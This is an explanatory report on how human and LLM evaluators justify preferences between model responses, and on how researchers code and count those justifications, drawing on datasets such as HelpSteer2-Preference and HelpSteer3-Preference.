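# The criteria human and LLM evaluators cite when they justify judgements of model responses

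## What a written justification is, and what counts as a criterion

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer one question in many ways, and developers need a way to tell which answers are better. A program can check the result of an arithmetic problem, but advice, explanations and poems have no answer key, so developers rely on judgement. In a pairwise comparison, they show an evaluator a query and two responses and ask which response is better. The evaluator's choice is called the verdict. The evaluator may be a person, often a paid worker, or another language model, which researchers call an LLM judge. Thousands of these verdicts are used to rank models publicly and to train new ones.

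Many projects also ask evaluators to explain their judgements in writing. This explanation is the justification, which some papers call a "rationale". *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a collection of comparisons in seven languages, uses "rationale" for any free-text defence of a preference, whether a person or a judge model wrote it. Justifications are usually short. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked for one or two sentences, between 10 and 50 words, for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset of some 40,000 comparisons. Mikhailov and colleagues asked for two or three sentences on each of five criteria, with specific strengths or weaknesses, and asked evaluators not to use AI tools.

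### What the reasons are for

The simplest use of a written justification is quality control. Human evaluators have to read both responses properly to defend a choice, and *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that asking for reasons makes them more careful. A justification also gives a supervisor something to check. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about how AI assistants handle private information, an LLM reads each explanation and records which response it supports, which exposes any mismatch with the evaluator's actual choice. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), evaluators choosing between two long research reports must fill in a "dominant reason" field, which is used only for auditing and quality control.

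Developers also read justifications to find out what their data contain. A justification may explain, for example, that one response won because the other had a date wrong, which the verdict alone would not show. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, released human-written reasons alongside their verdicts for this purpose. They also tried training a judge on the reasons, so that it would write out a comparison before picking a winner. In *RLBFF* (2025), an LLM extracts explicit principles from human feedback, along with the words that support each one. These principles then help to train reward models, which score responses to train chatbots.

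Researchers who audit LLM judges disagree about what makes a justification good. *R-Align* (2026) accepts a judge's reasons if they capture the decisive factors in a human expert's explanation. *Judging the Justification* (2026) accepts any valid, well-supported reasons for the verdict, whether or not an expert would have given them. The two standards give different results when a response has more than one real flaw and the judge picks one the expert didn't mention.

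### Two answers about coffee

*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) uses the query "Is coffee good for you?" to introduce an experiment on what evaluators do when they know who is asking. The example below uses the same query, with fictional responses and evaluators.

Response A has a bold heading, "Coffee and your health", and three bullet points under it: "Coffee is rich in antioxidants", "Caffeine improves alertness" and "Three or four cups a day suits most adults".

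Response B is one plain paragraph: "It depends. Coffee is fine for most adults in moderate amounts, but caffeine can push blood pressure up for a few hours after each cup. Anyone with high blood pressure should keep it low and ask a doctor how much is safe."

Ines prefers Response A. She writes, "The bullet points make it easy to read, and it is shorter. It answers the question. Most of Response B is about a medical condition the user never mentioned."

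Tom prefers Response B. He writes: "It covers the effect on blood pressure, which Response A leaves out, and the point about caffeine is accurate. It also sounds like advice from a sensible person, where A reads like a leaflet."

Each of these reasons appeals to a criterion, a quality that the evaluator counts for or against a response. Malaviya and colleagues sort criteria into two families. Surface criteria (clarity, conciseness, style or formatting, tone, and length) concern how a response presents its material. Content criteria (relevance, correctness, completeness, level of detail, and context adherence) concern the material itself. Context adherence means how well the response meets the user's stated requirements. The two justifications look like this when marked up with these criteria.

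| Evaluator | Words in the justification | Criterion | Family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines, for A | "The bullet points make it easy to read" | formatting, clarity | surface |
| Ines, for A | "it is shorter" | length | surface |
| Ines, for A | "It answers the question" | relevance | content |
| Ines, for A | "a medical condition the user never mentioned" | relevance | content |
| Tom, for B | "which Response A leaves out" | completeness | content |
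| Tom, for B | "the point about caffeine is accurate" | correctness | content |
| Tom, for B | "sounds like advice from a sensible person" | tone | surface |

As a rough test, a criterion belongs to the surface family if an editor could change that quality without changing the information in the response. Formatting passes, because an editor could turn Response B into bullet points and keep its content. Length is harder to classify, because cutting words tends to cut facts too, and an evaluator who praises a response as "thorough" could mean that it contains more information or only that it is longer.

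Both evaluators mix the two families, and neither has written anything false. They reach opposite verdicts because the query is underspecified, meaning it leaves out something an evaluator needs in order to say which response is better.

### The user has high blood pressure

Malaviya and colleagues supply the missing information, which they call context, as a follow-up question with the user's answer. In their example for the coffee query, the question is whether the user has hypertension (high blood pressure), and the answer is yes.

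Ines's best reason no longer holds. She faulted Response B for dwelling on a condition the user never mentioned, but those sentences are now the most relevant part of either response. Her claim that Response A "answers the question" fails too. The user wanted to know whether coffee is good for somebody with hypertension, and "three or four cups a day suits most adults" is an answer about other people that could be harmful to act on. Her remarks about bullet points and length are still true, and Response A is still easier to read, but it is hard to see why that should outweigh a missing warning.

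Tom does better. His point about completeness is stronger, because the omission that might have mattered to some readers now matters to the person asking. His point about accuracy is unchanged, since caffeine has the same effect on blood pressure whoever is reading. His remark about tone still holds and is still minor. He can now also cite context adherence, because Response B suits the condition the user reported and Response A ignores it.

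Tom and Ines had only the query to go on, so each had to imagine the user. Tom happened to imagine one closer to the real user, but that doesn't show he was the better evaluator. If the user had been healthy and wanted quick reassurance, Ines's complaint about Response B would have been fair.

The reasons that changed were the ones about relevance and completeness. These criteria depend on what the user needs, so an evaluator who doesn't know the need has to guess whether a response meets them. Surface criteria, such as the use of bullet points, can be checked without knowing anything about the user, and Malaviya and colleagues suspected that evaluators without context would rely on them for that reason.

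### Why the split matters, and when presentation is a good reason

Suppose a developer runs a thousand comparisons on queries like the one about coffee, gives the evaluators no context, and gets back mostly justifications like the first half of Ines's. The model that writes like Response A ranks first. The developer has learned that people like its layout, but a person with hypertension who uses the ranking to pick a chatbot learns very little about which one will give useful advice. If the developer then trains on the verdicts, the next model may well use more bullet points without giving more warnings.

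Surface criteria can still be legitimate, because users often care about presentation and sometimes ask for it. If the coffee drinker is reading on a phone in the queue and wants a single sentence, "it is shorter" is a serious point in favour of Response A, though a one-sentence answer that kept the warning would be better than either response. Malaviya and colleagues list length, format, style and tone among the things a query may leave unspecified, along with the user's expertise and location. Once the user has asked for a certain length, a remark about length is also a remark about context adherence, and a researcher who sorts reasons into two families has to decide where to put it.

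Wang and colleagues settle one version of this problem by rule in their guidelines for HelpSteer2-Preference. They told evaluators to rank instruction following first, then correctness, then formatting, then clarity, and to treat any format the user had requested as a matter of instruction following. In one sample prompt, the user asks for a list marked with lower-case letters starting from D. The losing response uses capital letters, and the sample justification lists this as a fault, along with some wrong facts about respiration. Letter case is a superficial feature, but here it counts as instruction following because the user specified it.

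Presentation can also matter when nobody has asked for a particular format. A hurried reader may miss a warning in the middle of a solid paragraph, so there is a case for putting Response B's warning in bold. Similarly, under the guidelines in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, headings, bold text and bullets count only to the extent that they make a report more coherent or help it meet the information need. The family a reason belongs to shows what the reason is about, not how good it is, so content criteria can also supply bad reasons. An evaluator can praise "more detail" that is really padding, or credit a response with accuracy without having checked.

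### Instructed, stated and operative criteria

An evaluator's criteria can mean what the evaluator was told to look for, what the evaluator wrote, or what actually determined the choice, and these can all differ.

Instructed criteria are the ones in the guidelines or the prompt, such as the ranking in HelpSteer2-Preference. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) has a stricter ranking, in which evaluators consider length, fluency, politeness and formatting only if the two responses are otherwise equal. Some instructions name no criteria. For comparisons without context, Malaviya and colleagues asked their LLM judges only to say which response is better and then briefly justify the choice.

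Stated criteria are those the evaluator names in the justification. They can leave out criteria in the instructions or add others. Suppose Ines and Tom had both received the rule that puts correctness first. Tom mentions accuracy. Ines does not, but she may still have checked both responses, found no errors and moved on to what separated them. Tom also makes a comment about the leaflet that has little to do with the rule.

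The design of the task also affects what evaluators write. The form used by Mikhailov and colleagues has a separate box for safety, so evaluators have to write something about safety even when the query is about an actor's first film. HelpSteer2-Preference has no option for a tie between two acceptable responses, and under its guidelines, evaluators should prefer the shorter response when everything else is equal. A justification from that dataset that cites brevity may therefore reflect the guidelines more than the evaluator's own preference.

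Operative criteria are the ones that moved the verdict, whether or not the evaluator named them. A quality was operative if changing it alone would have changed the verdict. To test whether formatting was operative for Ines, one would strip the heading and bullets from Response A, keep the words, and ask her again without her remembering the first time. If she switched to Response B, formatting was operative. If she stuck with A, she may have chosen it for some reason other than the bullet points she praised, perhaps even one that nobody writes down, such as its being on the left of the screen. Or formatting and brevity may each have been enough to decide the verdict, so that removing one of them changes nothing. Psychologists have long had grounds to doubt people's accounts of their own choices, and *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) extends that doubt to people and LLM judges who compare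 AI responses.

With LLM judges, the order of writing also matters, because a language model generates each piece of its output based on what came before. Malaviya and colleagues had their judges give the verdict before the justification, so the text of the justification cannot have influenced the verdict. Other judges, including those in *Judging the Justification*, write their reasons first. Those reasons could have influenced the verdict, though the model might have made the same choice whatever reasons it wrote.

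How much a gap between stated and operative criteria matters depends on the use. If the aim is to stop paid workers from clicking at random, a justification is useful even when it is partly an afterthought. For an audit of an LLM judge, the justification also needs to name the criteria that determined the choice. Two judges could both choose Response B and cite its warning about blood pressure, even though one would have chosen whichever response was longer. Their justifications would look the same, and a researcher who tallied the criteria in them would count only the stated ones.

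## How justifications are coded and counted

To count the reasons given in a set of justifications, a researcher labels the text using a fixed list. Social scientists call this coding, and they call the list and its rules a codebook. The researcher chooses the unit of text that gets a label, writes the codebook, applies it, checks that a second coder would apply it the same way, and counts the labels. Each of these choices can change the final percentage.

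The percentages depend on the unit counted. Ines and Tom wrote five sentences about the coffee responses, containing seven reasons. Three of the seven reasons (43%) and two of the five sentences (40%) concern the surface. If the unit is the whole justification, the figure is 100% for both surface and content criteria, because both justifications mention each kind at least once. A coder who can give each justification only one label has to guess which reason mattered most to Ines, because she didn't say.

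Coding each reason separately gives the most detailed count, but coders then have to agree on where one reason ends and the next begins. A common compromise is to label the whole justification and allow several labels. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, did this with explanations that language models wrote after choosing between two literary passages. They read several hundred explanations and drew up six criteria, including clarity, genre fit and compliance with a formal rule, from the arguments that kept recurring. Coders had to quote a short phrase as evidence for each label, which stopped them inferring a criterion from the general tone. They also recorded whether the criterion counted for or against each passage, since "shorter" can be praise or criticism.

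The coders recorded the criterion an explanation cited without checking whether its claims were true. If an explanation praised a haiku for its syllable count, they recorded an appeal to a formal rule even if the count was wrong. Likewise, Tom's remark that the point about caffeine is accurate counts as an appeal to correctness whether or not he looked it up. Haverals and Martin also hid the experimental conditions from the coders. A coder who knows that an evaluator saw the user's context may expect more remarks about relevance, and so find more.

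### Keywords, people and models

The easiest way to code justifications is to search for words. A list for conciseness might contain "brief", "concise" and "short". Anyone can rerun the search and see why a justification matched, and most matches will be right, though the search would also count "short on facts". The larger problem is paraphrase, because no list can include "gets to the point" and every other way of calling a response concise. Wang and colleagues found helpfulness keywords in 11.0% of the HelpSteer2-Preference justifications, while a language model judged that 77.5% discussed helpfulness. Paraphrase explains only part of that gap, because the question given to the model covered "helpfulness or understanding", and almost any reason for preferring a response has something to do with how helpful it is.

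Human coders handle paraphrase well, but they are slow. In Haverals and Martin's study, two researchers coded 98 pairs of explanations. Coding the full set of 5,846 pairs by hand would have taken hundreds of hours, so three language models coded it with the same codebook. A label counted if at least two of the three models applied it.

A model can also propose the categories. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked 7,434 people what they liked or disliked about AI responses on political issues. GPT-5 suggested 10 to 20 common reasons from each random sample of 200 comments. The researchers merged the suggestions by hand into 25 reasons for liking a response and 22 for disliking one, and a smaller model then marked each comment yes or no for every reason. They withheld the AI response from this model so that it would mark only reasons the participant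 had mentioned.

This approach can find reasons researchers would not have thought to list, such as the complaint that a response applied cost-benefit analysis to a moral question. But the categories may overlap, and a model answering 25 yes-or-no questions about one short comment may answer yes too often. For the default responses that participants liked, the percentages that Stray and colleagues give for the 25 reasons add up to about 490, or nearly five reasons per comment. The survey required only 60 characters. Many participants will have written more, but five distinct reasons is still a lot for casual feedback, so the model probably did answer yes too often.

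### Measuring agreement

If two coders work independently and reach the same labels, the codebook is at least usable. The obvious measure is the percentage of cases on which they agree, but some of that agreement would occur by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders read 100 justifications and record whether each one mentions a surface criterion, a kappa of 1 means they agree on all 100, and a kappa of 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance.

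| | Coder 2: yes | Coder 2: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder 1: yes | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Coder 1: no | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The two coders agree on 80 of the 100 cases, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each coder says yes 40% of the time. If they did so at random, both would say yes in 0.40 × 0.40 = 16% of cases and both would say no in 0.60 × 0.60 = 36%, which makes chance agreement 0.52. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.58.

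Now suppose the criterion is rarer. Both coders say yes to 5 justifications and no to 75, and they still disagree on 20. Observed agreement is still 0.80, but chance agreement rises to 0.745, because two coders who usually say no will often agree by chance. Kappa falls to about 0.22.

The same effect appears in real data. In Haverals and Martin's study, the two human coders agreed about as often on novelty (74%) as on genre fit (75%), but kappa was 0.27 for novelty, which few explanations mentioned, and 0.49 for genre fit, which many did. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that in four datasets where fewer than 14% of labels were positive, human coders agreed more than 85% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha was below 0.45. Alpha is a relative of kappa that can handle more than two coders. Those coders had no training, which may also have lowered alpha.

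A low kappa on a rare criterion can thus mean that the coders are unreliable or only that the criterion is rare, so readers also need the raw agreement to judge which. Neither figure is very informative if the sample contains hardly any positive cases. In *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), one label applied to 5.7% of posts, so a random sample of 100 would have contained about six positive cases. The researchers instead used a sample in which half the posts were positive according to one coder's labels. This provides more positive cases for comparing the coders, but the resulting kappa describes the enriched sample, not the full set of posts.

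### How well language models match human coders

Several teams compared LLM coders with human coders in 2026. Most teams used survey answers or chatbot replies rather than justifications for a verdict, but the coding task is much the same.

In *The As-If Machine* (2026), a study of how people think about distant policy risks, two people and an LLM gave a yes-or-no label to 200 open-ended answers. On the 100 answers that the researchers drew at random, the LLM's kappa with the two people was 0.71 and 0.66, and the people's kappa with each other was 0.80. The intervals around these figures are wide (0.39 to 0.93 for the 0.71), so the LLM may or may not be worse than a person at this task. Across all 200 answers, the LLM's kappa with the two people was higher, at 0.91 and 0.80, against 0.83 between the people. However, the researchers had picked the other 100 answers using an LLM's labels, which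 can inflate agreement with the LLM.

Agreement also varies from label to label within a study. In *Same violence, different answer* (2026), native speakers of nine languages who had worked on gender-based violence coded 542 chatbot replies about coercive control. Kappa between the automated codes and the human consensus was 0.91 for the overall outcome, but only 0.65 for whether a reply countered the user's self-blame. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), the researchers analysed a label only if the LLM's kappa with a human coder exceeded 0.60, so they dropped two labels with kappas of 0.54 and 0.28.

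Haverals and Martin coded justifications, so their results are the closest to this report's subject. They compared the majority label of their three models with the labels both human coders agreed on. The table gives precision (the share of the models' labels that the coders confirmed) and recall (the share of the coders' labels that the models found).

| Criterion | Kappa between the two people | Models' precision | Models' recall |
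|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and sound | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Formal rules | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Clarity | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Genre fit | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Naturalness of voice | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.93 |
| Novelty | 0.27 | 0.77 | 1.00 |

The models rarely missed a criterion that both people had marked, but they often marked criteria that only one person or neither had marked. Both people marked an argument about naturalness in 26 of the 196 explanations. With a recall of 0.93 and a precision of 0.38, the models must have marked it in roughly 64, so reporting their count would make naturalness look more than twice as common. The extra labels were not necessarily wrong, since the two people disagreed on 29% of the explanations and one of them may have applied many of the same labels. Once coders agreed that a criterion was present, they nearly always agreed on which passage it favoured.

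Human labels contain mistakes too. For *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how sixty language models behave when a user pushes them, the author reviewed the cases where human and machine coders disagreed and corrected the human labels that had missed something. A second person then coded the same material without seeing the machines' labels. On whether a model had shown empathy, the kappa between the author and this second coder was 0.33 with the original labels and 0.83 with the corrected ones. Machine coders therefore seem to catch things that human readers miss. They were less useful for designing the codebook, because it took human labels to find out which categories two readers would apply in the same way, and a person to settle the disagreements.

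People still need to check the coding when several models do it. In *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026), three LLMs coded students' free-text answers and gave identical sets of labels to 58.9% of them. The researchers point out that agreement between models shows that the coding is reliable, but not that it matches human judgement. For example, all three models could code "detailed" as a remark about length even if human coders would not.

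If researchers keep adjusting a codebook until the LLM agrees with people on one sample, they fit the codebook to that sample. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of the mental health advice that chatbots give, avoids this. Eight people coded 300 responses, with two people coding each. The researchers used 100 responses as a checkpoint and held back the other 200 for a single comparison with the LLM coder at the end.

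### How coding errors distort a comparison

Suppose an LLM coder finds surface criteria in 30% of justifications from evaluators who had no context, and in 24% from evaluators who had it. How much of that difference is real depends on two error rates. Sensitivity is the share of justifications with a surface criterion that the coder labels correctly. Specificity is the share of justifications without one that the coder correctly leaves alone. The observed share is a mixture of correct labels and false alarms:

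observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Rearranging this gives the true share:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Correcting for a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90 changes the observed 30% to (0.30 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.75, or about 26.7%, and the observed 24% to about 18.7%. The gap grows from six points to eight. When the error rates are the same in both conditions, coding errors make a difference look smaller than it is.

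That reassurance no longer holds if the error rates differ between conditions. If specificity is 0.94 in the second condition, the true share there is about 22.8%, and the gap halves to just under four points. Unequal error rates can also produce a gap where none exists. If the true share were 20% in both conditions, with the same two specificities, the coder would report 25.0% and 21.8%.

Malaviya and colleagues had GPT-4o sort justifications written with and without context into two families, content and style. Their comparison depends on GPT-4o making mistakes at similar rates in both sets of justifications, but there is good reason to expect the rates to differ. An evaluator without context may write "better explained" or "more detailed", which a coder could easily take for a remark about style. An evaluator who knows the user has hypertension is more likely to write "gives a limit for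 people with high blood pressure", which is clearly about content.

The remedy is to check the LLM coder against human coders separately in each condition, on a fairly large sample. A specificity of 0.90 estimated from 100 justifications has a margin of error of about plus or minus six percentage points, so a sample of that size is too small to distinguish 0.90 from 0.94. If researchers select the justifications by the LLM's labels, the estimates of sensitivity and specificity will be wrong unless they reweight the sample to match the full set.

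### Where surface meets content

The correction above assumes that human coders know the right answer. For some common remarks, there isn't one until the codebook supplies it.

Clarity belongs in the surface family when it means "easy to read". But an evaluator who writes "Response B is clearer about who should cut down" is praising information that Response A lacks. This comment fails the editor test from the previous section, because no editor could make Response A clear about who should cut down without adding a fact. Wang and colleagues blurred the distinction further by telling their evaluators that a response can provide clarity through an explanation or an introduction, both of which add content. Haverals and Martin's coders were consistent about clarity, but that only shows that they recognised talk of clarity, not which family it belongs to.

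Detail and length are harder to classify because researchers have categorized the same words differently. Malaviya and colleagues count level of detail as content and length as surface. Wang and colleagues list "detailed", "thorough" and "comprehensive" as keywords for verbosity, along with "long". A sensible rule is to classify a justification by what the evaluator names. "It explains why caffeine raises blood pressure" is about content, and "it is three times as long" is about the surface. "More detailed" on its own could mean either, so it is better to give it a separate label than to have each coder guess.

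The same rule separates conciseness from relevance. "Too wordy" is a complaint about conciseness, while Ines's objection that Response B dwells on "a medical condition the user never mentioned" is about relevance, even though cutting those sentences would also shorten the response. Some codebooks merge the two, which can then be separated only by rereading the text. Wang and colleagues' guidelines penalise needless words and irrelevant information under one heading, and one of Stray and colleagues' categories, "clarity and conciseness", covers plain language as well as the absence of fluff.

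Coders can't classify a comment about formatting from the justification alone, because "it used a table" belongs to a different family of criteria if the user asked for a table. But showing coders the user's request also reveals that the evaluator had context, so they are no longer blind to the condition. One solution is to have coders record only that the justification mentions formatting, and then use the stored context to mark which formats the user had requested.

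It is safer to code narrow criteria and group them into families at the end, because the researcher can then move doubtful criteria from one family to the other and check whether the result holds. For example, if 10% of justifications cite level of detail and no surface criterion, reclassifying detail as a surface criterion raises the share of justifications that cite surface criteria by ten percentage points, which is more than the gap in the example above.

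### Long justifications and vague ones

Longer justifications tend to receive more labels because they have room for more reasons. Suppose every sentence has a 15% chance of mentioning formatting. A one-sentence justification will mention it 15% of the time and a four-sentence justification 48% of the time, even though the evaluators care equally about formatting. The chance of a false positive also grows with length. The HelpSteer2-Preference justifications average about four sentences, whereas HelpSteer3-Preference asked for only one or two, so the share of justifications that mention a criterion is not comparable between them. Comparisons between people and LLM judges have the same problem whenever one group writes more.

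A researcher can reduce the effect of justification length by reporting each criterion as a share of all the reasons given, or by counting only the first reason in each justification. But an evaluator may write more because there was more to say, and adjusting for length then removes a real difference. The first reason given may also just be the easiest to put into words.

Some justifications are too vague to yield any criteria. For *Robots-Dont-Cry*, Gros, Li and Yu (2022) asked crowd workers to rate whether a machine could truthfully say various lines of dialogue and to explain some of their ratings. The researchers sorted 215 explanations by hand into 20 categories, giving two labels to 36 of them. The largest category held 80 explanations that were too unclear to classify, such as "It is very useful and also comfortable", even though filters had already removed more than half of the survey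 responses. The explanations came from one crowdsourcing platform in 2022, and later projects with better-paid or better-trained evaluators may get far fewer unclear ones.

An "unclear" label lets coders record a vague justification without guessing what the evaluator meant or marking it as containing no surface criterion. Guessing is the worst option, but marking it that way is not much better, because it treats the lack of a clear statement as evidence that the criterion was absent. The researchers who coded the engineering students' answers had an "unclear" label. They left blank answers out of the count, but kept typed non-answers such as "NA" and coded them as uncodable.

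The researcher still has to decide whether to include unclear justifications in the denominator. In the 2022 study, the most common clear explanation, given by 25 people, was that machines can't have feelings or preferences. That is 12% of all 215 explanations, or 19% of the 135 that the researchers could classify. If one group of evaluators writes more vague justifications than another, dropping them will raise the percentage for every other criterion that group cites.

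## What human evaluators say they judge by

Much of the evidence about the reasons people give for their judgements comes from two NVIDIA datasets, HelpSteer2-Preference (2024) and HelpSteer3-Preference (2025). Paid evaluators wrote the justifications in both, following detailed guidelines. Other projects gave evaluators no ranking of criteria, and the reasons those evaluators gave look rather different.

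For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues hired evaluators through the data company Scale AI. Three to five evaluators independently judged each pair of responses. Each evaluator first rated both responses on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose the response they preferred, marked it as slightly better, better or much better, and explained the choice in a free-text box.

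After filtering, the released set has 24,698 justifications, averaging 483 characters. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgements of each pair and removed pairs where even those three differed widely. This raised agreement on the verdicts from 0.489 to 0.843, on a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily. They also dropped the 7.6% of justifications that never stated outright which response was better. Some of these listed strengths and weaknesses without comparing them, and others called the responses equal, although the form had no such option. The filtering makes sense for training a model, but it leaves mostly reasons from evaluators who were sure of their choice and whose colleagues agreed with them.

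### What the HelpSteer2 evaluators cited

Wang and colleagues took 6,618 justifications, one per pair of responses, each from an evaluator whose choice matched the overall result. They then used a language model to check whether each justification discussed each criterion on a list. By the model's count, 61.4% discussed correctness or completeness, 30.3% coherence or clarity, 23.6% verbosity and 8.0% complexity. The evaluators had just rated the responses on these same qualities, so it is not surprising that they mentioned them.

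The model also checked for 24 other factors, from a list that Sharma and colleagues drew up in 2023 for a study of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. Wang and colleagues sorted these factors into three groups. Of the justifications, 90.1% mentioned a factor close to the dataset's own five ratings, 5.9% mentioned a "stylistic" factor, and 1.4% mentioned a sycophantic one, such as agreement with the user's opinions. Wang and colleagues took the low figures for stylistic and sycophantic factors as a sign that their guidance had kept evaluators focused on substance.

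That conclusion depends heavily on how the factors are grouped. The table lists the more common factors and whether each is classed as a surface or content criterion.

| Factor | Share of justifications | Group in HelpSteer2-Preference | Family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 63.7% | close to the five ratings | content |
| Well written | 38.0% | close to the five ratings | surface |
| Relevant | 36.7% | close to the five ratings | content |
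| Rigorous | 22.3% | close to the five ratings | content |
| Concise or focused | 19.7% | close to the five ratings | surface |
| Truthful | 16.0% | close to the five ratings | content |
| Well structured | 13.5% | close to the five ratings | surface |
| Well supported | 13.3% | close to the five ratings | content |
| Engaging | 2.7% | stylistic | surface |
| Friendly | 1.4% | stylistic | surface |
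| Persuasive | 1.0% | stylistic | surface |

"Stylistic" here means something like charm. This group, the 5.9%, also includes polite, funny, optimistic and motivating. Good writing, concision and structure are all in the 90.1%, so Ines's remark that the bullet points make Response A easy to read would count there.

At least 38% of justifications cite one or more surface criteria, because 38% cite "well written". The total could be as high as about 80% if hardly any justification cited two. The published figures don't narrow this range, but they do show that 5.9% is far too low an estimate of the share of evaluators who care about presentation.

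Evaluators may also care about a quality they rarely cite. If both responses are polite, politeness is no reason to choose between them. Wang and colleagues make this argument about coherence, on which responses in the dataset averaged 3.64 out of 4, and it applies equally to friendliness.

### HelpSteer3 and the differences between tasks

HelpSteer3-Preference has more than four times as many pairs as HelpSteer2-Preference, judged by over 6,400 evaluators from 77 countries and regions. Wang and colleagues divided it into general, STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics), code and multilingual tasks. Evaluators needed a relevant degree for STEM tasks, software engineering experience for code and fluency in the language for multilingual tasks. Wang and colleagues then searched the justifications in both datasets for keywords associated with each of the five ratings.

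| Justifications | Correctness | Coherence | Verbosity | Complexity | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, all | 49.4% | 49.5% | 31.2% | 9.2% | 215 |
| General | 49.4% | 50.0% | 31.3% | 8.6% | 228 |
| STEM | 62.4% | 56.5% | 33.5% | 10.7% | 223 |
| Code | 55.1% | 54.0% | 38.0% | 12.5% | 247 |
| Multilingual | 41.9% | 39.1% | 21.7% | 6.0% | 144 |
| HelpSteer2 | 67.7% | 66.5% | 46.5% | 17.1% | 483 |

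The clearest difference is between STEM and general tasks. Correctness keywords are 13 percentage points more common in justifications for STEM tasks than in those for general tasks. The two sets of justifications are about the same length, so length can't explain the gap. Wang and colleagues suggest that factual correctness matters more for a science question than for, say, a request for a story.

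Every keyword group is less common in the multilingual justifications. They are about a third shorter than average, which explains much of the difference. The relative frequencies of the groups hardly change between rows, and coherence keywords are nearly as frequent as correctness keywords in every row. HelpSteer2-Preference has the highest figure for every keyword group and by far the longest justifications.

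The evaluators' instructions may partly explain the code figures. Evaluators of code had to consider whether a response had enough explanatory comments and followed established coding styles. Wang and colleagues think this is why verbosity and complexity come up more often for code.

The recounted figures in the HelpSteer2 row differ widely from those in the 2024 paper, where the same keyword lists gave 12.9% for correctness, 3.5% for coherence and 4.0% for verbosity. The earlier search covered only the 6,618 selected justifications, but these are about as long as the rest, so the selection can't explain such a large difference. The recount is more believable because it would be hard to write a four-sentence comparison of two responses without using a word on the correctness list, which includes "correct", "missing" and "information". The recount also puts helpfulness keywords at 39.2% rather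 than 11.0%, which removes a good part of the gap between keyword and model coding described in the previous section.

### Why 5.9% and 31% can both be right

In the 2024 NVIDIA dataset, 5.9% of justifications cite style, while in the other NVIDIA dataset 31.2% cite verbosity. These figures count different things, because the 2024 "stylistic" group doesn't include length. Conciseness is instead part of the group that reached 90.1%.

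The verbosity keywords also include words such as "detailed", which evaluators often use to praise the information in a response. Wang and colleagues used a narrower criterion, asking a model to classify whether each justification discussed "verbosity or succinctness". The model classified 23.6% of the HelpSteer2-Preference justifications as doing so, about half the share that the keyword recount found. The comment that a response "gives more details about photosynthesis" would match the keyword search, but a model could reasonably classify it as being about completeness.

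The coherence group also combines "numbered" and "format", which are about the surface, with "relevant" and "irrelevant", which are about content. Calculating surface and content shares for either dataset would therefore require going back to the text.

### How the instructions shape the reasons

Wang and colleagues ranked the criteria for HelpSteer2-Preference and told evaluators to choose "slightly better" only if the responses did not differ in instruction following or correctness, the top two criteria. This leaves mostly formatting, clarity and length as reasons for a slight preference. The sample justification for a slight preference cites "style and formatting", along with some additional facts. About a third of all pairs ended with a slight preference overall. Under this rule, a dataset with more closely matched responses would have more slight preferences and therefore more surface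 reasons such as formatting, even if the evaluators' values were identical.

HelpSteer3-Preference changed the ranking of criteria, putting overall helpfulness first, then correctness and completeness, then coherence and clarity, and finally length and complexity. In most cases, evaluators were not to let length and complexity directly affect their judgement unless the responses were tied on everything else. Nearly a third of the justifications still contain a verbosity keyword. Some evaluators were probably using "detailed" to mean complete, which the rules allowed, and some were breaking ties. Others may have mentioned length because they had been asked to rate it, or may have ignored the instruction. The keyword counts can't distinguish between these cases.

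The rating form also gave evaluators wording they could reuse. It had tick-boxes for faults such as incorrect information, missing key information, irrelevant material and awkward phrasing. Someone who has just ticked "Key information is missing" is likely to write something similar when explaining their judgement.

Evaluators had to write a justification of 10 to 50 words that opened with a sentence such as "@Response 1 is slightly better than @Response 2". That sentence takes up eight words, which leaves very little room for the reason in a short justification. Evaluators also had to avoid vague statements and the first person. These rules make the text easier for a program to process, but they discourage admissions such as "I just liked this one more", so the reasons sound more objective than the judgements may have been.

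The percentages describe evaluators working under a particular set of rules, though the reasons they gave may still be true. To measure their effect, a researcher would have to give the same pairs to evaluators with and without the rules.

### When "correct" means "detailed"

"Correctness" has a broader meaning in these datasets than in ordinary speech. The HelpSteer2 guidelines count an incomplete answer as less correct than a complete one, and the keyword list for correctness includes "complete" and "informative". Using more specific questions, the model coder found that 63.7% of justifications discussed how informative a response was, while only 16.0% discussed how truthful it was. Much of the apparent concern for correctness therefore seems to be concern for how much the response covered.

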